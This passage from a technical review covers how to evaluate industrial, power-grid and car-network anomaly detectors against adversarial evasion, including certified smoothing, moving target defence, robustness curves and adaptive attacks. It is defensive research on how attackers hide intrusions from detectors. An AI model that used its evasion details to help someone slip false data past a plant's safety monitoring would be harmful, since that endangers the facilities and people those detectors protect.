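The measured score of 0.80 is not guaranteed, because changing all 22 physical features by 0.1 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.47. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 and 1,000 noisy copies can certify at most 0.25, even when every copy gets the same label. A stronger attack, such as one that averages over the noise, might therefore lower the score further. Macro-F1 also does not show how many attacks the perturbations hid.

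### Self-ensembles

For a fixed σ, the only way to enlarge the radius is to raise p, the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Averaging several networks raises p because their errors partly cancel, but training five networks takes five times as long as training one.

In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024), Dong, Li and colleagues proposed a version that is faster to train. They train a single network on noisy series with about a tenth of the time steps blanked out at random. To classify a series, they apply five fixed masks to each noisy copy, average the network's five outputs and count the result as one vote. On a dataset of chlorine readings, training took 275 seconds, compared with 1,338 for five separate networks. The method saves time only in training, because each decision with 1,000 noisy copies still takes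 5,000 runs of the network.

The table gives accuracy and average certified radius for a convolutional network on the chlorine data. The masks in the last column blank out continuous stretches.

| σ | One network | Five networks | Self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1%, 0.14 | 82.0%, 0.16 | 81.0%, 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 59.5%, 0.24 | 61.7%, 0.36 | 60.4%, 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 54.8%, 3.23 | 54.7%, 3.65 | 54.5%, 3.75 |

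At σ = 0.4, the self-ensemble more than doubles the radius of a single network with about the same accuracy. The much larger radii at σ = 1.6 are probably worthless, because a detector that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. All twelve combinations of network and method that Dong and colleagues tried at this noise level scored between 53.7% and 55.1%, as one would expect if they gave nearly every series the same label.

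Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that such a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also found that training methods that raise the average make models less robust on hard inputs. For a plant detector, hard inputs are likely to include subtle attacks. Reporting certified recall at a few stated radii avoids this problem.

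Dong and colleagues advise against masks for LSTM-based networks because a missing step can disturb everything the network computes afterwards, but their results are mixed. At σ = 0.2, random masks raised an LSTM-based network's accuracy on the chlorine data from 59.1% to 64.1% and its average radius from 0.15 to 0.24. On one set of movement recordings, the masks lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 70.3%.

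In an attack test on the chlorine data, the method helped against small perturbations. At σ = 0.4, PGD perturbations of length 0.25 succeeded against 98% of series without smoothing, 55% with one smoothed network and 24% with random masks. Perturbations of length 1.0 succeeded against 84% even with the masks. On the movement recordings, the masks gave no clear advantage over a single smoothed network.

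### Certificates for shifted signals

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of change when signals shift in time. If a pump starts one second late, its record might change from 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The shape is the same, but the Euclidean distance is 1. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first stretches the two series to line them up as well as possible, keeping the steps in order and the endpoints matched, and then measures the remaining difference, which is zero in this example.

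*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first anomaly detector with a certified robustness guarantee in dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. The guarantee covers changes in value combined with shifts of up to four time steps. The method works with existing detectors trained only on normal data, without retraining them.

A normal-only detector gives a score instead of a label, so the method takes the median score over 1,000 noisy copies. If the readings change by a Euclidean length r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the current scores, Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of an attack window's scores is above the alarm threshold, no change of length 0.25 can hide the attack. (The software also allows for sampling error in the percentiles.)

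The next step converts r into a DTW radius e. A time shift can produce a large Euclidean change at almost no DTW distance, so e has to be smaller than r. For each reading, the method finds the highest and lowest values within four steps on either side. The distance to the farther of the two is the reading's slack, the amount it could change through a shift alone. If S is the square root of the sum of the squared slacks and M is the largest slack, then e = 0 whenever r ≤ S, and otherwise

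e = √(M² + r² − S²) − M

This works for steady signals but not for abrupt ones. A pump that switches once in the middle of the window gives eight readings a slack of 1, so S is at least 2.8. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, r cannot exceed about 1.2, so no such window can be certified.

The formula also seems to contain an error. The proof assumes that the attacker needs the least change beyond the slack when all of it goes into one time step. Spreading it over all the steps in proportion to their slack requires less of it and gives e = r − S. For 50 readings with a slack of 0.05 each and r = 0.5, the published formula gives e = 0.31 and the corrected one gives e = 0.15. The radii below may therefore be too large.

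Liu, Alpcan and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, server logs and a water dataset with nine signals. The table gives the water results for 50-step windows and σ = 0.5. The F1 scores use point adjustment, which inflates them.

| Detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Windows certified | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA | 0.515 | 0.598 | 95.2% | 0.070 |
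| TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99.1% | 0.120 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |

The largest mean radius, 0.189, is about 0.009 per value when spread over the window's 450 values. Coverage was much lower on some other datasets, at 51% to 54% of windows for one set of spacecraft data.

The 99.5% figure is weak evidence that the detector resists evasion, because it counts every window with a radius above zero, whether or not the detector labelled it correctly. Only about 1% of the water test data is anomalous, so nearly all of these certificates protect normal windows from induced false alarms.

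The same paper also reports an attack with a DTW budget of 1.0, well above the mean radii in the table. Under this attack, COUTA's F1 on the water data fell from 0.516 to 0.240 without a defence, but was 0.423 with ordinary certified smoothing and 0.525 with the new method. Computing a certificate does not change the detector's output, so the new method's advantage over ordinary smoothing must come from other differences, such as the use of the median or the added denoising step.

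### A changing pool of models

Moving target defence changes the detector itself, rather than randomising its input as smoothing does, so that what an attacker has learned about the detector goes out of date. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) applies this to classifiers that detect a = Hc injections, the false data that pass the residual test. These classifiers are feed-forward networks that read one set of measurements at a time, not sequence models.

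The operator trains a base model, makes ten copies of it and randomly changes each copy's weights by up to 10%. The operator then trains each copy further on injections of a different size, and some copies also go through adversarial training. The ten models decide by majority vote, and the operator replaces the whole pool at regular intervals. A perturbation that fools one model may fail on the others, so it is less likely to fool most of them.

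The defence can also change the grid. Many networks have devices that adjust the reactance of a power line, an electrical property that affects how much power the line carries. Changing the reactances turns H into a new matrix H′. An injection built from the old H generally does not have the form H′c, so it leaves a residual that the control centre can detect. But the change also makes the grid more expensive to operate.

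Chen and colleagues simulated the IEEE 14-bus system and measured recall on perturbed injections. They expressed the size of the grid change as an angle between the sets of readings that the old and new grids allow.

| Defence | Angle | Recall | Preparation time | Extra operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six adversarially trained | none | 94.2% | 3,832 s | 0 |
| Grid change and residual test | 0.4 | over 99% | 0 | 1.6% |
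| Grid change and one retrained model | 0.4 | over 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Grid change and pool of ten, one adversarially trained | 0.15 | over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

A large grid change catches more than 99% of the injections without any neural network, so the main benefit of the pool of models is a lower operating cost. With the smaller angle of 0.15, the grid change alone caught only 9%. Voting among ten models takes about 0.1 milliseconds, which is negligible for a control centre.

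All of these results depend on the attacker's limited knowledge. The attacker computes the perturbation from the base model's weights and the old H, but does not know the weights of the ten models in the pool or, after a grid change, the new reactances and the retrained base model. In effect, the experiment measures how well a transfer attack works. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changing the reactances every few hours is often enough to stop an attacker from learning them.

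They also report a recall of zero for four static defences, including two kinds of adversarial training. The attacker knew the current parameters of each static defence but not those of the pool, so the difference reflects the attacker's knowledge as well as the quality of the defences. Between updates, the pool is an ordinary fixed ensemble, so an intruder who copied it from the control centre's computers could optimise a perturbation against all ten models at once. The 94.2% figure does not measure how many injections the pool would catch in that case.

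## Comparing defended and undefended models across attack budgets

A fair comparison changes only the defence, whereas Chen and colleagues' comparison of moving and static defences also changed what the attacker knew. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train both models on the same data, with the same number of random seeds.
2. Set each model's threshold so that both have the same false-alarm rate on held-out normal windows, with the defence switched on.
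3. Choose attack budgets from zero up to one that should defeat any detector.
4. At each budget, compute a fresh attack on each model, using the same attack windows and the same list of signals the attacker can change.
5. Record recall for each seed and each type of attack.

Plotting recall against the budget gives a robustness curve for each model. The gap between the two curves at ε = 0 shows how much the defence reduces recall on undisguised attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. If a detector still catches attacks at a very large budget, the attack algorithm is probably failing.

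Step 4 matters because a perturbation works best on the model it was made for. In the car-network tests in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), perturbations computed on one LSTM cut its detection score from 0.66 to 0.21, while those computed on three other recurrent detectors cut it only to between 0.31 and 0.41. Reusing the undefended model's perturbations therefore gives the defended model an easier test.

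With five seeds and four nonzero budgets, the procedure requires ten trained models and 40 attack runs. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also compares industrial detectors across budgets and seeds, but its attacker contaminates the training data instead of evading the detector.

### A worked example

Suppose a water plant has a classifier and a copy of it adversarially trained at ε = 0.05. The inputs run from 0 to 1, and the test set has 200 attack windows and 9,800 normal ones. Both models raise false alarms in 1% of normal windows. All the numbers are invented.

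| Budget ε | Undefended recall | Defended recall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.66 | +0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 |

The defended model misses eight more undisguised attack windows than the undefended one, but catches 72 more at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1 the gain is still 0.25, but the defended model misses 65% of the attack windows, so a large gain doesn't mean the detector is usable.

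The row to use depends on the threat model. Readings from the level sensor used earlier span 1,100 mm, so ε = 0.05 allows a change of 55 mm. If the attacker can change the level by only 12 mm, the relevant budget is about 0.01 and the gain is 0.12.

Overall recall can also hide a loss on one type of attack. The 200 windows might divide like this at ε = 0.05:

| Attack | Windows | Undefended recall | Defended recall |
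|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden false level reading | 110 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| False pump command | 50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Slow drift in a level reading | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The defence has made slow drifts harder to detect, perhaps because the model learned during training to ignore small, steady offsets. If the operator fears slow drifts most, this defence is the wrong choice despite its overall gain of 0.36.

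### Drawing the curve

Instead of fixing a few budgets in advance, the evaluator can find the smallest budget that hides each attack window. If dᵢ is that budget for window i, and dᵢ = 0 for windows the detector misses anyway, then

recall(ε) = the share of attack windows with dᵢ > ε

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to find dᵢ, the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on input i, using attacks that need a fixed budget, such as PGD. The evaluator runs a binary search for each input, halving the range of possible budgets with each attack run. Finding dᵢ to within 0.001 on a range from 0 to 0.2 takes about eight runs.

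A larger attack budget ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so recall should never rise as ε grows. But an attack algorithm can still fail to hide a window at ε = 0.1 after hiding it at ε = 0.05. To correct for this, the evaluator counts a window as hidden at a given budget if any attack has hidden it at that budget or a smaller one.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several attack algorithms and keeps the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each input. The true minimum may be smaller, so a measured curve may be too high but not too low. If the algorithms work less well on the defended model than on the undefended one, the measured gain is also too high.

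At the far end of the curve, a budget that defeats every detector may also be large enough to turn the attack into normal plant operation. It helps to mark the threat model's budget on the plot and use results beyond it only to check the attack algorithm.

### Rankings that change with the budget

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the attack budget ε, but many researchers kept reporting results for a single budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of the 22 papers they examined from three leading machine-learning conferences did this.

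They also showed that the ranking of defences can depend on the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared four training methods meant to make models robust. At ε = 1/255, standard adversarial training had the lowest error of the four, 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92%, while a method with a provable bound on the loss had the lowest, 73%. Both budgets are within the range researchers normally use.

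Testing at a few more budgets helps in practice but doesn't guarantee that the same model will do better at the budgets left untested. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there can be two classifiers such that one does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second.

More recent models have the same problem. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean perturbation budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) suggests a similar interpretation of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, in which each model is most robust at a different ε.

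The type of attack can also reverse a ranking. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* tests an undefended LSTM and GRU, with budgets in standard deviations. Both are about 90% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.10, the LSTM is more accurate under FGSM (60% against 52%), but the GRU is more accurate under PGD (35% against 33%).

The results between those budgets are unclear because the paper's text and table give different figures. For FGSM at ε = 0.05, the LSTM is ahead in the text, at 76% against 71%, but behind in the table, at 66% against 71%.

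### The uncertainty of a gain

The gain of 0.36 in the worked example comes from a sample of 200 attack windows. If the windows are independent, the 95% confidence interval is

0.36 ± 1.96 · √(0.30 · 0.70/200 + 0.66 · 0.34/200) = 0.36 ± 0.09

The true gain therefore probably lies between 0.27 and 0.45. By the same formula, the loss on undisguised attacks is 0.04 ± 0.06. This interval includes zero, so the test can't establish whether the defence causes any loss. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 1,700 independent attack windows.

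Both models are tested on the same windows, but the formula treats them as if each had its own sample. A paired calculation usually gives a narrower interval. Suppose that at ε = 0.05 the defended model alone catches 80 of the 200 windows and the undefended model alone catches 8. The gain is still (80 − 8)/200 = 0.36, but the interval shrinks to ±0.08.

Windows from the same attack are rarely independent, and this usually matters far more. If the 200 windows come from ten attacks of 20 windows each, and the gains within an attack have a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth only

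200 / (1 + 19 · 0.5) ≈ 19

independent windows. The interval widens to about ±0.30, so the true gain could be as small as 0.06. Resampling whole attacks, as recommended earlier for recall, accounts for this without anyone having to estimate the correlation.

None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. Suppose five pairs of models, each trained with a different seed, have gains of 0.28, 0.30, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. The average is 0.36, and its 95% interval is again about ±0.09, this time because of the seeds alone. Testing one pair of models on more windows would not reduce this uncertainty.

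### Summary measures

Papers often condense the curves into one number per model. For the worked example, the usual summaries are:

| Summary | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at ε = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Normalised area under the curve, ε from 0 to 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Attack success rate at ε = 0.05 | 67% | 25% |
| Median smallest successful perturbation | 0.030 | 0.076 |
| Share of lost recall recovered at ε = 0.05 | – | 58% |

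Recall at a single attack budget is easy to understand, but the reported gain depends on which budget is chosen. In this example, the gain could range from −0.04 to +0.36.

The normalised area is the average recall over the range of budgets. To calculate it, the evaluator joins the points with straight lines, measures the area underneath and divides by the width of the range. The result depends on where the range ends. The defence nearly doubles the area over budgets from 0 to 0.2, but raises it only from 0.56 to 0.76 over budgets from 0 to 0.05. The area also gives every budget the same weight, so half the weight in the table falls on budgets above 0.1, where neither detector is much use.

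Scionis and colleagues end the range of attack budgets where the curve of an ideal model reaches zero. On each input, this ideal model is as robust as the most robust real model. All the models therefore share the same upper limit, though adding a model to the comparison can move it.

*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also divides the area by the accuracy at the lowest budget. The result measures how well a model keeps its initial accuracy, which favours models that start badly. A detector that catches the same 30% of attacks at every budget would get a perfect score of 1.

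The attack success rate has a similar weakness. It is the share of initially detected windows that the attack hides, so it leaves out windows the detector missed from the start. For the undefended model, it is (0.92 − 0.30)/0.92 = 67%. If another detector's recall falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the rate is only 10%, which is better than the defended model's 25%, even though that detector catches far fewer attacks.

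The median smallest successful perturbation is the budget at which recall falls to one half, if windows that the detector misses without any perturbation count as zero. It describes a typical window, not the easiest ones to hide, which an attacker would choose first. A mean is worse, because it needs a value for windows that no attack could hide. Leaving those windows out distorts the mean in the same way that it distorts Flatscher and colleagues' hardness of evasion.

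The share of lost recall recovered is the gain divided by the recall the undefended model lost, here 0.36/0.62. This share becomes unstable at small budgets. If a tiny perturbation lowers the undefended model's recall from 0.92 to 0.91 while the defended model stays at 0.88, the share is −0.03/0.01, or −300%.

### Accuracy and F1 when most windows are normal

In the worked example, 98% of the windows are normal. The table shows how this imbalance affects accuracy and weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size), assuming that the attacker does not alter normal windows.

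| Model and budget | Recall | F1 for attacks | Weighted F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ε = 0 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.990 | 98.9% |
| Undefended, ε = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.975 | 97.6% |
| Defended, ε = 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.984 | 98.3% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 0.970 | 98.0% |

The perturbation makes the undefended model miss two thirds of the attacks it had caught, but lowers its accuracy by only 1.2 points. The defence then more than doubles recall and raises accuracy by 0.7 points. A detector that never raises an alarm has higher accuracy than the undefended model under attack.

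In *Adapt or Get Schooled*, a master's thesis from the Polytechnic University of Milan (academic year 2024–25), Viti tested attack detectors for the internal networks of cars. On data from a Chevrolet Impala, a fully connected network was 98.9% accurate but caught none of the 63,280 attack messages. One of Viti's two forms of adversarial training changed neither figure.

When a detector covers several attack classes, a fall in weighted F1 can understate the damage. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* reports that FGSM at ε = 0.10 reduced its LSTM's weighted F1 from 0.96 to 0.63. Macro-F1, which gives all ten classes equal weight, was 0.25 under the same attack. Recall fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for distributed denial-of-service attacks, from 0.80 to 0.01 for injection attacks and from 0.88 to 0.12 for password cracking.

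Even these numbers don't measure evasion because, like Raj and colleagues' accuracy figures, they count confusion between attack types as errors. The reported 37% evasion rate has the same problem, because it counts changed labels, and the LSTM also labelled about 15% of the perturbed normal windows as attacks. To measure evasion, an evaluator would merge the attack classes into one and report recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

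### Training budget against test budget

Many papers test adversarially trained models only at the attack budget used in training. The grid also includes results at other attack budgets. Its first two rows repeat the worked example with the middle training budget, and the other rows are more invented models of the same kind.

| Training budget | Test ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
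| None | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.82 | **0.66** | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | **0.83** | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.62 | **0.48** | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | **0.28** |

A paper that tested each model only at its training budget would report only the bold values. Each is the highest in its column, so this test shows every defence at the budget where it compares best with the others. For the model trained at 0.2, the paper would report a gain of 0.26 but omit that the model misses 36% of undisguised attacks and that the undefended model outperforms it at ε = 0.01.

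Testing only at the training budget also does not show how the model performs against larger changes, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that budget. The model trained at 0.05 has a recall of 0.66 at that budget, but its recall falls to 0.35 when an attacker doubles the change.

Risse and colleagues found signs of this effect in image classifiers. On two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the robustness curve changed slope near the attack budget used in training. They suggest that training may move the decision boundary just far enough from the inputs that attacks within that budget can't cross it, which lowers the measured error without making the model much more robust in general.

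With five seeds, the grid requires 25 trained models and 100 attack runs. If that takes too much compute, testing one defended model at half and at twice the attack budget it was trained on is enough to show whether its robustness ends abruptly.

### Removing perturbations that end the attack

Some measures are meant to describe robustness without an attack budget. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) examines three of them for industrial use. Empirical Robustness (ER) is the average size of the perturbation that changes the model's answer, relative to the size of the input. Local Loss Sensitivity measures how steeply the loss changes around the input. CLEVER uses gradients sampled near the input to estimate the smallest perturbation that could change the answer.

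Their main objection is that none of these measures checks whether a changed input keeps its true label. The measures therefore can't distinguish an evasion from a change that ends the attack, such as reopening valves that the attacker had closed to cut off a district's water. Local Loss Sensitivity and CLEVER also need gradients, so they can't be used on models such as random forests. The original ER also counts a change from one attack type to another, even though the alarm would still sound.

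Perales Gómez and colleagues propose four steps instead:

1. Train the detector and, on the same data, two or more "support models" of a different kind.
2. Perturb attack windows until the detector scores them as normal.
3. Discard a perturbed window if most of the support models also consider it normal, on the assumption that it has become harmless.
4. Calculate ER from the remaining windows.

ER is the average of ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖ over windows x and their perturbed versions x′. The tests used an LSTM and a 1D-CNN on the Tennessee Eastman process, with 52 signals and windows of five readings. The support models were a random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees. The attack took up to 100 FGSM-like steps of 0.005 standard deviations each towards the label "normal", and stopped as soon as it succeeded.

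| | LSTM | 1D-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on clean data | 0.929 | 0.976 |
| Windows hidden, of 4 million | 2.65 million | 3.01 million |
| Hidden windows discarded as harmless | 10% | 15% |
| Median ER of the rest | 0.601 | 1.110 |
| Median CLEVER score | 0.023 | 0.046 |

Perales Gómez and colleagues conclude that the 1D-CNN is about twice as robust as the LSTM, and both ER and CLEVER support this. But the attack hid 75% of the windows from the 1D-CNN and only 66% from the LSTM, and the LSTM still does better when the harmless windows are excluded. ER leaves out the windows that the attack failed to hide, so it cannot reflect this advantage. The two robustness curves probably cross, with the 1D-CNN better at small budgets and the LSTM better at the largest one.

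The ER values are also easy to misread. The inputs are standardised, so a signal at its average value counts as zero, and the ratio is large because many windows lie close to the average. An ER of 1.11 therefore does not mean that the attacker had to more than double the readings. In this test, no value could move by more than 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 standard deviations.

The filter in step 3 may also discard a real evasion as harmless, because a perturbation may fool the support models for the same reason that it fools the detector. Perales Gómez and colleagues choose tree-based support models to make this less likely, but Raj and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a neural network also fooled a random forest. The support models, with F1 scores of 0.844 and 0.781, are also less accurate than the detectors.

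The filter is unnecessary if the false data reach only the detector, and a simulator is more reliable if the data also reach the controller. The study does not include a defended model, but steps 1 to 3 would also work for one, with a robustness curve in place of ER.

### Clean detection and robustness in car networks

Viti compared defended and undefended models and examined whether robustness reduces detection on clean data. The detectors read messages from the Controller Area Network, which connects a car's electronic control units. A fully connected network read single messages, while a CNN and an LSTM read 40 messages at a time. The data came from five vehicles.

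The attacker could change only the eight data bytes of an attack message, and the software rounded each changed byte to a valid value. Viti trained with budgets of up to 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 51 of the 255 steps in a byte. The first method, which the thesis calls self-adaptive, generates perturbations using the current model, as in ordinary adversarial training. The second uses a separately trained "teacher" model with fixed weights.

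The tests used BIM and PGD at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, and a version of DeepFool. The table averages the results over the vehicles and, for the success rates, over all five attack settings. The transfer attacks use perturbations computed on the other models.

| Model | Clean F1 | White-box success | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, undefended | 0.774 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| LSTM, self-adaptive | 0.865 | 4.6% | 17.4% |
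| LSTM, teacher | 0.857 | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| CNN, undefended | 0.813 | 10.6% | 41.2% |
| CNN, self-adaptive | 0.826 | 4.6% | 26.4% |
| CNN, teacher | 0.841 | 5.4% | 24.4% |

(The transfer figures are higher because they count only perturbations that had already fooled the model they were computed on.)

Adversarial training appears to improve robustness and clean detection, but the LSTM's entire gain in clean F1 comes from the Impala, where the undefended model raised false alarms in 7.5% of normal windows. On the other four vehicles, average F1 fell slightly, from 0.868 to 0.861 with self-adaptive training and 0.856 with the teacher. Viti suggests that adversarial training prevents overfitting, but with only one set of results per model and vehicle, a single poor training run could explain the apparent benefit.

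Some of the success rates are misleading because each model starts from a different recall. The last column multiplies clean recall by the share of initially detected attacks that stayed detected.

| Model and vehicle | Clean recall | White-box success | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Kia Soul, undefended | 0.54 | 2.0% | 0.53 |
| Fully connected, Kia Soul, self-adaptive | 0.97 | 7.3% | 0.90 |
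| LSTM, Subaru Forester, undefended | 0.34 | 18.3% | 0.28 |
| LSTM, Subaru Forester, teacher | 0.29 | 8.2% | 0.27 |

Adversarial training more than triples the attack success rate on the Kia, yet the defended model catches far more attacks than the undefended one. On the Subaru, it cuts the success rate by more than half, but the defended LSTM catches slightly fewer attacks. The defended LSTM's false-alarm rate also fell, from 1.4% to 0.5%, so it might have caught more attacks than the undefended LSTM if their thresholds had been set to give the same false-alarm rate.

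Averaging over vehicles also distorts the comparison. With self-adaptive training, the mean success rate of adversarial evasion against the fully connected network rose from 11% to 27%. The undefended average leaves out the Impala, because the undefended model detected no attacks on that vehicle and evasion had nothing to hide. The defended model detected some, and evasion hid nearly all of them. On the four vehicles included in both averages, the success rate fell from 11% to 9%. Viti recognises that the apparent loss of robustness is mostly a product of the evaluation.

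The test data are also less varied than their size suggests. For the Impala and the Subaru, the test set has only two distinct malicious messages for each type of attack, repeated many times. A detector tends to catch either all copies of a message or none, so thousands of attack messages provide little independent evidence.

Viti infers from the average size of the successful perturbations that adversarial training protected the models mainly against large changes and less against small ones, and proposes trying a smaller training budget. The inference is shaky because the averages exclude every failed attack. Both fixed test budgets were also at or below the training budget, so the results give little evidence about larger changes. Training separate models at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and testing each from 0.01 to 0.4 would show whether training protects mainly against large changes and whether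 a smaller training budget improves protection against small ones.

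## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The comparison procedure in the last section computes a new attack on each model. Many studies instead use a static attack, computing perturbations once, usually on the undefended model, and replaying them against the defended one. This shows whether the old perturbations still cause errors in the defended model, but not whether new ones would.

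The toy classifier from the first section illustrates the difference. Its score was s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ − 1.8, and changing each input by 0.1 lowered an attack's score from 0.6 to −0.3. Suppose the defended version has the score

s′ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ − 0.6

The defended model, s′, also gives the unperturbed attack a score of 0.6. Replaying the old perturbation raises that score to 0.9, so the defence seems to work perfectly. But a perturbation computed on s′ lowers it to −0.3, the same score that the old perturbation produced on the original model. The two models are therefore equally vulnerable, but to perturbations in different directions.

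*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) uses static attacks to test a defence of the same name for network intrusion detectors. The defence keeps ten defended models and trains a selector model to choose one of them for each input. The tests used nine attack algorithms at four budgets to create 36 fixed sets of perturbed connections, and every defence was tested on the same sets. On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, average macro-F1 under attack was 85% for SAGE, 76% for the best single defence and 36% with no defence. These scores apply to an attacker who doesn't know about SAGE. An attacker who did could search for inputs that fool whichever model the selector chooses for them.

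### How much transfer tests miss

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* lets us measure how much damage a test with a transferred attack misses. It tests two LSTMs and two GRUs trained on normal traffic inside a car to predict each message from the previous 39. In one of its attacks, an intruder gradually moves a signal to a false value over 25 messages. The evasion algorithm then adjusts each false message for up to 50 steps, stopping once it passes as normal.

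The table gives the recall of each detector. Bold marks the direct attacks, which use the detector's own gradients.

| Source of the perturbations | Short LSTM | Long LSTM | Short GRU | Long GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Short LSTM | **0.17** | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Long LSTM | 0.36 | **0.12** | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Short GRU | 0.37 | 0.37 | **0.14** | 0.35 |
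| Long GRU | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 | **0.17** |
| Same design, separate training data | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Direct attacks lower average recall from 0.62 to 0.15. Perturbations made with a different model trained on the same data lower it only to 0.38. When that other model was trained on separate data, average recall is about 0.51, whether or not it shares a design with the model under attack.

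None of these detectors has a defence. But if someone presented the short GRU as a defended version of the short LSTM and tested it on the perturbations made for the LSTM, recall would appear to rise from 0.17 to 0.38. A static test can therefore show a gain of 0.21 just because the second model is different.

A determined attacker could probably transfer perturbations more successfully than this, because the algorithm stops as soon as it fools the source model, leaving little margin for fooling another. Some evasions also brought the signal so close to normal that the attack no longer had an effect, which makes all the perturbed recalls look worse than they should.

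Knowledge of the detector mattered just as much on physical equipment. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) attacked five detectors, including a CNN and an LSTM, on a laboratory liquid-mixing system controlled by an industrial PLC. Their attacker learned by trial and error when to disturb the process. Recall fell by 17% to 28% in the black-box tests, 29% to 69% in the grey-box tests and up to 99.95% in the white-box tests. The disturbances changed the physical process, so these results have no ε and don't belong on a robustness curve.

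### How researchers broke earlier defences

Image researchers learned to distrust static tests after a series of published defences failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

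*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the three forms of masking that they identified. All three can occur in plant detectors:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as when the software rounds each reading.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, for example after passing back through a long recurrent network or many purification steps.

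*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) drew on this experience to recommend assuming that the attacker knows the defence, designing an attack for that defence, and checking that the attack itself works. The advice proved hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 further defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests.

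Also in 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the model. They ran it on more than 50 published image models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. According to the automated-driving review, testing with AutoAttack has become an unwritten rule.

AutoAttack is a useful minimum test, but it runs the same four attacks on every defence. It also needs changes to suit a plant detector. The standard software can alter every input value, including signals outside the attacker's control. One of its loss functions compares the scores of at least three classes, so a detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack" needs a different version of that function.

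Nearly all of this work concerns images, and intrusion detection has been slower to adopt adaptive tests. For example, the tests of diffusion purification and pseudo-feature padding described earlier used only static attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also criticises the reliance on static attacks in testing defences for language models.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

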